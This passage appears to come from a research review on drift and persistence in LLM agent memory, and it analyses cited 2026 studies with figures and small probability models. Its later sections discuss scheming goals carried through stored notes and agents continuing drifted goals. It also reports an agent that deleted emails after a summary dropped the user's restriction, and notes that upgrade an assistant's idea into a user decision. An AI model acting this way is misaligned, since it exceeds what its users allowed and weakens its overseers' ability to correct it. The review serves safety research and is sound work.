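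Their alternative, ACE, stores notes as a list of separate entries. A model attempts a task, draws lessons from the record of the attempt, and writes the new lessons as short entries. An ordinary program then adds these to the list, so the wording of older entries normally stays the same. The system also counts how often the model found each entry helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates.

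Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the small edits by running ACE with and without them on the app tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent completed 63.7 percent of tasks without notes, 67.3 percent with fully rewritten notes, and 76.2 percent with small edits. This is good evidence that small edits make notes more useful, but it doesn't show whether the fully rewritten notes moved toward a default or only lost detail.

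Small edits also can't remove a bias that enters when the model first writes a lesson. In the household game that Zhang, Lin and colleagues used to test faulty memories, GPT-5-mini succeeded 52 percent of the time without memory, 60 percent with ACE and 81 percent with the past episodes themselves.

The quality of the feedback also matters, because new evidence protects a memory only if the system can tell what the evidence means. On a task of labelling items in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 percent without notes. When ACE updated the notes after each item, the score rose to 76.7 percent if ACE had access to the correct answers, but fell to 67.3 percent if it didn't.

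Occasional harmful lessons did little damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a version that first built its notes from training examples. When they inserted harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy on the financial task fell from 78.3 to 76.1 percent. With harmful lessons at every step, it fell to 66.7 percent.

The main drawback is length. On the app tasks, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task with ACE and 172,000 without notes. Much of this text is the same from one call to the next, so a provider can reuse earlier computation. In a test with GPT-5.1, this cut the bill for input by 83 percent. On the financial task, limiting the list to 10,000 tokens worked as well as limiting it to 100,000.

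### Checking notes against a permanent log

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement called SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory). The agent works from notes that can change, while the system keeps an append-only log of raw observations. The system rejects any new note that contradicts a set of protected facts, and it periodically corrects the stored notes against the log.

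Their example of drift is a user who says "I like mild spicy food". Repeated summaries turn this into a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. The figure showing this is an illustration, not an experimental result. Going back to the user's actual words would prevent this drift, but the contradiction check might not, because liking spicy food doesn't contradict liking mild spicy food.

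Lam and colleagues also prove a limit on drift. If each update adds at most ε of error, the error after T updates is at most Tε. Correcting the notes every N updates limits the error to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves. With a correction every 10 updates, the limit after 1,000 updates is about 10ε plus that remaining error, instead of 1,000ε.

The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part. Lam and colleagues also predict that, without correction, drift will grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates. They suggest testing this over more than 100 turns on an existing memory benchmark, but they report no such test. Drift toward an attractor would instead level off. In the two-pull example, a note that starts at 8 can never drift by more than 3.6 points.

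A permanent record can make a correction possible. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that records seeing a sheep on a hillside and later decides to go back for food. It enlarges the original image, finds that the animal is a wolf, and corrects both its note and its plan. With only a text note that said "sheep", the agent could not have found the mistake.

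But models are unreliable at checking notes against a log. Liu and Zhao had three models decide whether to store 391 notes, 78 of which the earlier conversation didn't support. The models accepted between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method. Showing the models more of the conversation helped them keep valid notes whose citations were incomplete, but it also made Gemma and Llama accept more unsupported notes.

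More detailed checks caused the opposite problem, making two models reject most valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to verify four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 percent. Qwen's hardly changed. These checks test whether the conversation supports a note, while SSGM's test whether the note contradicts protected facts, so the rates don't carry over directly. But they show that a model with access to the evidence can still make the wrong decision.

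Checking every note also slows the agent down, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge. A strict check can make the memory too rigid, for example by rejecting a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one.

### Writing the memory afresh for each request

Another option is to stop carrying the notes forward. In *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes a new memory whenever the log or the user's request changes. It reads the request and part of the raw log, but no earlier memory. Each entry gives a claim about the user, the evidence for it, when it applies, and whether it still holds, so an order for oat milk marked "this delivery only" should not affect later orders.

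The model's default can still affect the text, but the effect can't build up from one memory to the next, because every new note starts from the evidence and moves only one step toward the default, as in the last row of the table above.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences and 771 tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. These results are for an agent based on a large Qwen model.

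| What the agent reads | Correct answers | Tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0% | 8.6% |
| Summary of the history | 48.4% | 7.0% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 13.1% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 13.0% |

The component tests suggest that working from the log does not by itself explain the advantage over the summary. When an untrained version of the writer worked directly from the log, the agent answered only 38.3 percent of questions correctly if the writer could not see the request and 39.3 percent if it could, both below the score with no memory. When Lu and colleagues hid the request from the trained writer, accuracy fell to 40.0 percent.

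Most of the gain on these questions therefore came from training the writer to select what was relevant to the request. The experiment didn't vary how many times a model rewrote the memory, so it can't show how much drift the design avoids.

The writer must run again for each new request. It read a median of 7,125 tokens each time, and 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one GPU, or 17 seconds each. But the agent then read a memory of about 515 tokens instead of a history of nearly 32,000.

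A bigger problem is that the writer can't read a long log in full. On the preference questions, it received only the first 32,000 characters of each history, so it would miss any later change in preference. Limiting its input further, to 5,000 tokens or fewer, lowered accuracy by about 14 to 17 points. An agent that runs for years would need a good way to choose which parts of the log to read, and that choice could introduce its own bias.

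### Errors that return through the log

A raw log also contains traces of the agent's earlier notes, because those notes influenced the actions it records. Suppose a household agent has a mistaken rule to look for every object in the fridge first. Its log fills with visits to the fridge. If someone deletes the rule, a model that looks for lessons in the log may write it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction.

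The two-pull model can include a simple version of this. Suppose a share c of the new evidence only repeats what the note already says. The pull toward the independent evidence then falls from b to b(1 − c). With c = 0.5, the equilibrium in the earlier example drops from 7.1 to 6.6, even though the agent receives as many new records as before.

Anti-Persistence, the design in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, keeps records of past attempts and their outcomes, but after each task it discards the advice that a model derived from them. For each task, the agent retrieves records of similar attempts and either uses them directly or has a model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selection rule chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks.

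The researchers tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, with ten rounds of learning. The average success rate was 59.9 percent with Anti-Persistence, 53.5 percent with stored records alone, 49.0 percent with stored advice alone and 49.3 percent with both records and advice. Anti-Persistence also chooses its form of advice for each task, which may account for part of its lead.

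A second comparison isolates the effect of storage better, because the agent used fresh advice in both versions but stored it for later tasks in only one.

| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

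Storing advice lowered success in all four cases, though by very different amounts. This could have happened because the advice was wrong or irrelevant, even if the same errors did not return in new advice.

To look for errors that return, the researchers flagged stored advice if tasks that used it had a lower success rate than tasks that didn't. They then traced each new piece of advice to its ancestors, meaning the advice that had been available during the attempts it was based on. In most of the six settings, new advice was more likely to be flagged if it had a flagged ancestor, with a difference of up to 55 percentage points.

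This is an association, and task difficulty could explain it. Advice about a hard kind of task will be flagged more often because those tasks fail more often, and its descendants will tend to concern the same tasks. The study reports no group sizes for this analysis and doesn't present the association as causal.

Anti-Persistence doesn't prevent influence through the log either, since temporary advice still affects the actions that the system records. It used about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored records alone, but these counts don't reflect the amount of text in each call. The log also keeps growing, and the agent may have to work out the same lesson many times.

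### Can an agent do without lasting abstractions?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that raw episodes were often more useful than notes derived from them, but they don't think an agent can rely on episodes forever. Histories grow without limit, and lessons from many separate records are hard to combine. In their words, "compression and transfer ultimately require abstraction". They recommend keeping episodes and abstractions in separate stores, so that writing a general lesson doesn't destroy the evidence for it.

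Stored lessons can help when they are correct. In a small test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23 percent of 30 app tasks without rules, 40 percent with correct rules that GPT-5.5 had written in advance, and 20 percent with incorrect ones.

Screening rules before storage had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, checking each rule with GPT-5.5 raised the success rate of a memory of stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. Adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. So a rule that passes a check can still be worse than advice written for the task at hand.

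It can also be hard to tell a good abstraction from drift. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a note about using a desk lamp in the household game. The note began as a description of one action, gained support from episodes with other objects, and later stopped listing those objects. In the same run, the agent at first failed to find an apple and a potato. After later searches succeeded, the agent wrote in its notes that the failures were due to the effort of searching.

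These two examples were selected, but they show what useful consolidation might look like. The advice that took over GPT-5-nano's notes was also about the desk lamp. From the wording alone, both memories might seem to contain a general lesson. They differ in whether the episodes support the lesson for the tasks it is meant to cover, and checking that requires the original episodes.

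## Would a goal or disposition written into memory persist or fade?

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that a model's developers and users did not intend, while appearing to cooperate. Training can put such a goal into a model's parameters, which stay the same across sessions. But an agent may also pick up a goal during a session, from something it reads or from its own reasoning. That goal disappears when the session ends unless something carries it into the next one, as stored notes could.

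Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, point out that agents can't hold on to goals over long contexts, which currently limits the risk of deception. Notes that hold a goal steady would weaken this protection. Whether a disposition persists or fades also matters when people want an agent to keep it, such as a habit of asking before it deletes anything.

### Two predictions

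Suppose an agent's notes include an instruction to always favour one supplier. If rewriting returns unusual content to the model's default, this should gradually become an ordinary instruction to compare suppliers. Toxicity faded like this in the telephone-game experiments.

The goal might persist because it has its own basin, so that later rewrites restore it after a small change. It might also persist because the agent copies it, as many memory systems do with entries that don't need editing. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, the weaker model's chains kept planted errors at least 83 percent of the time.

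Whether a goal persists depends largely on whether it behaves more like a tone or a fact when the text is rewritten. Anger shows in the wording, so a model that tends toward calm wording removes it. A rule about suppliers can already be calm and businesslike, so the model's default style would change it little.

The same two-state model as for "The drug may help" and "The drug helps" shows what one would have to measure. The states are now a memory with the goal and a memory without it. Let u be the chance that a session removes the goal, and v the chance that a session adds it to a memory without it. Now compare many chains that started with the goal and many that started without it. The difference between the shares that contain the goal after n sessions is the trace of the starting point:

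trace = (1 − u − v)ⁿ

In the long run, a share v / (u + v) of the memories contain the goal, wherever they started.

| Chance of losing the goal | Chance of gaining it | Trace after 20 sessions | Trace after 100 sessions | Long-run share with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 83% |

The first row shows the goal fading, and the second shows it persisting, at least over the lifetime of most agents. In the third row, the chains lose the influence of their starting point as fast as in the first, but most of them end up with the goal because it is part of the model's default, so rewriting adds it to memories that never contained it.

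*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same geometric decay for a biased vote that passes through a series of unreliable links. The formula assumes constant rates, which may not hold for real notes.

### How often does a summary drop an instruction?

Studies of context compaction have measured some loss rates for users' instructions, though not for hidden goals. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

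These figures don't fit a constant loss rate. If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, less than 2 percent would be left after ten. About a third were left, which implies an average loss of about 7 percent per summary after the first. Perhaps a rule that gets into one summary is easier to copy into the next. But the models differed a lot in how much they dropped, and the figure for the tenth summary includes only runs with at least ten compactions, so the loss may have slowed because the mix of runs changed.

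Whether an instruction persists also depends on its kind. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as instructions on what to build.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a user message that meant only "continue" led to deletions in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the restriction. In a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept 17 percent of such restrictions on average. A separate program that extracted the restrictions and attached them to the summary kept more than 90 percent.

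This is good evidence that unprotected instructions can fade quickly, but it's not very reassuring about scheming. Summaries tend to keep the objective and lose the limits on how to pursue it. If hidden goals follow the same pattern, a hidden goal written into the notes as the task itself would last much longer than a human's restriction on it.

### Stances weaken as agents pass them on

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) followed a planted opinion through chains of three agents. Each agent judged whether Taiwanese voters should recall an official, on a scale from −1 to 1. All three received the same official evidence. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. The later agents saw the previous agent's stance and reasons, but not the comments.

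The comments moved the first agent by 0.171, but the shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third. When an agent received a stance that differed from its own reading of the evidence, it moved on average about a quarter of the way back to that reading. Three agents are too few to show whether the shift would disappear or level off. *Contagion Networks* (2026) found much faster fading, with about 1.3 percent of an evaluating model's preference left after three handoffs.

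Both results suggest that a goal written into memory would fade, but a goal may differ from an opinion about a case. Hsu and colleagues gave every agent evidence that could correct the inherited stance. In the two-pull model, such evidence is a pull away from the note's content. If the goal is to favour a supplier, purchase records could show that the policy wastes money, but they can't show that the goal is false.

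Their chains also suggest what would help a goal last. When agents passed on only a stance and a confidence level, the average departure from the later agents' own judgments was 0.021. It was 0.067 with reasons alone and 0.097 with everything. A note that explains why a goal matters may therefore last longer than a bare instruction. (The reasons could also state a conclusion, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the argument.)

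The influence was also hard to detect, because searching the messages for the planted claims would have missed most of it. Only 4.9 percent of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but the stances of the other 95.1 percent shifted by 0.147.

### A history can hold a goal in place

Menon and colleagues told agents managing a simulated fund to maximise profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Newer models resisted this pressure for 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted toward reducing emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal.

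In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its standing instructions to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before answering, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In some models, a goal can therefore persist through the history after the instruction that created it is gone.

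An old goal may also persist outside the notes. In some runs, the models invested new money correctly but kept the shares that the earlier agent had bought for the wrong goal. Clearing such an agent's memory would leave those shares in its portfolio.

Stored experience can also override a disposition from training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then let it build a record of easy problems for which the tool was unnecessary. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Tool use also fell in the same model without this training, from 45.2 to 24.8 percent, so the decline wasn't specific to the trained habit.

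Opinions can shift in a similar way. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions before and after activities that added text to their context. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 percent. Grok 4's stated views on political questions shifted in 27.2 percent of cases after it read long political texts. Shifts were smaller when the models did their own research, which changed only 1.7 percent of GPT-5's stated views.

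The researchers measured the shifts immediately and list how long they last as an open question. In Ko and Geiping's debates, stances settled at levels that depended on the model, which suggests that a shift may not keep growing.

All three studies kept earlier text in the context instead of having the agent rewrite it. They show that a stored history can carry a goal or opinion forward, but not that a summary of the history would do the same.

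### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closer to the case of an agent with notes. Its agent, based on GPT-4.1-mini, began with a self-description that stressed care and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the original description but kept the memories.

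Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five workplace problems. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The fraction of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is the most direct evidence here that memory can preserve a disposition after someone has corrected the visible instructions. But it comes from five tasks and one family of models. The memories also recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers, so the agent may have been following what it took to be their wishes. The agent did not rewrite those memories over many sessions, so the test doesn't show how long they would last.

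Tallam's second experiment measured how far 240 answers from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 departed in meaning from answers under the original description. The remaining fraction was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that no agent had written. It contained nothing about being decisive, so the high fractions can't show that the agent remembered a disposition.

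The short answers in memory may have led to short replies. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration. The measure also counts any difference from the original answer as drift, including differences caused by a change in context. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects from memory. A useful comparison would keep the original description throughout and add irrelevant text of the same length.

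### Notes that nobody checks

A goal may also persist because an agent doesn't question its notes. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note banned a discount that had failed, but a later record had lifted the ban. In the main run, agents checked the source of the ban about a fifth of the time and followed the outdated note 77.3 percent of the time.

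Agents usually stopped following the outdated note once they looked up the current record. When Nakayashiki required one of the two lookups to be for the ban, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record, compared with 34 of 150 when agents chose both lookups themselves. In a later test, telling agents to prioritize notes that restrict a possible action also removed most of the errors. With four lookups instead of two, agents usually checked the ban without being told to. The experiment therefore shows that an outdated note can keep its influence when agents have few lookups, in a scenario where that note was the one that mattered.

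Consolidation can make a note look even more settled. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remember if a claim came from the user or only from a tool, a third party or the assistant itself. With 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. For example, a note could record the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

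The averages support both predictions. Only 26 percent of the claims without the user's backing made it into memory, so most faded at the first step. But 17.8 percent of the claims, about two thirds of those that survived, were recorded with too much authority. An agent's own idea is therefore likely to disappear, but if it survives, the notes may present it as something the user wants. Zhan and colleagues tested only one consolidation, so they did not show whether such a note then lasts longer.

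### Agents that can edit their own character

*MicroVerse*, a simulation by Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing whether a seeded disposition persists. It places 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where they need water to survive. Seven of them have ruthless characters. Each agent has a fixed original profile and a current profile, which it can revise once it has accumulated enough important memories.

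The more obvious result from one set of three 40-step runs is that most profiles stayed the same. Only 8 of 75 agent histories included a revision. Ruthless agents had a net gain of two limits that protect others in each of two runs, and no net gain in the third. The most helpful agents had no net change in such limits. The direction of these changes fits a return to the model's cooperative default.

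A revision also doesn't have to weaken the original disposition. In a longer set of runs, the largest group of new limits concerned self-deception. One ruthless agent wrote, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." The agent promised to be more honest about the will to power without giving it up.

Ng and colleagues do not attribute the changes to a trained default. They ran no comparison without assigned characters, and many agents died before they could revise anything. The revision prompt also showed the original profile every time, so a ruthless agent could always recover its starting character. An agent that replaces its only copy of its profile couldn't do this. The study also tracked what the agents wrote about themselves, which may not match how they would behave.

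### What if the default is the problem?

Fading helps only if the model's default is better than the note it replaces. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied what agents put into an empty memory by running six models three times each for ten cycles, with persistent notes and no task. Some agents started projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

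GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all three runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. The other three models varied. If the 18 results had been distributed among the models at random, we would expect fewer than one model, on average, to have the same result in all three runs. Szeider mostly used low temperatures, which would make repeated runs more alike, though Grok 4 showed all three patterns at temperature zero.

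One o3 agent set out to build a knowledge base, chose ant colonies as its subject, and by the tenth cycle was debugging an algorithm that grew out of that work. So a goal that a model invents for itself can last at least ten cycles. But the agents could still read their full history, so their notes weren't the only thing preserving the goal.

None of these goals was harmful. If a model tended to adopt a harmful one, clearing its memory would help only briefly. At the rates in the last row of the table above, about half of the cleared memories would contain the goal again after seven sessions.

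Repetition might also strengthen a tendency that is barely visible in a single answer. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), chains of four identical agents divided probability among three people, such as candidates for an organ transplant. Each agent could read the earlier agents' reasoning. With all eight models, the probabilities became more unequal along the chain, and overall they favoured younger people, women and Black people.

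But the main measure counts any increase in inequality as bias. If the first agent gives a good reason for choosing one candidate, later agents may become more confident because they agree with it. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The results on demographic groups suggest a real default, but the rising inequality is weaker evidence that the chain strengthens it.

### The missing experiment

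No study appears to have put a goal into an agent's notes and followed it through dozens of rewrites. Such an experiment would need some chains that start with the goal and some that start without it, to estimate the chances of losing it and of gaining it. It should also vary whether the notes present the goal as the task, a user's preference or a passing idea, since the compaction results suggest that this could matter more than the goal's content.

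Researchers would have to test the agent's behaviour as well as read its notes, because a disposition can stop appearing under one prompt without being gone. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) showed this in a different kind of chain, in which each model learned from the previous model's output. With an empty system prompt, the trait under study no longer appeared in the answers but was still detectable in the model's internal activity. That trait was in the parameters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to notes.

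A short experiment could also miss slow fading. Suppose 50 chains run for 20 sessions each and none loses the goal. If the sessions are independent, the chance of loss is probably below 0.3 percent per session. At 0.3 percent, two thirds of agents with one session a day would lose the goal within a year.
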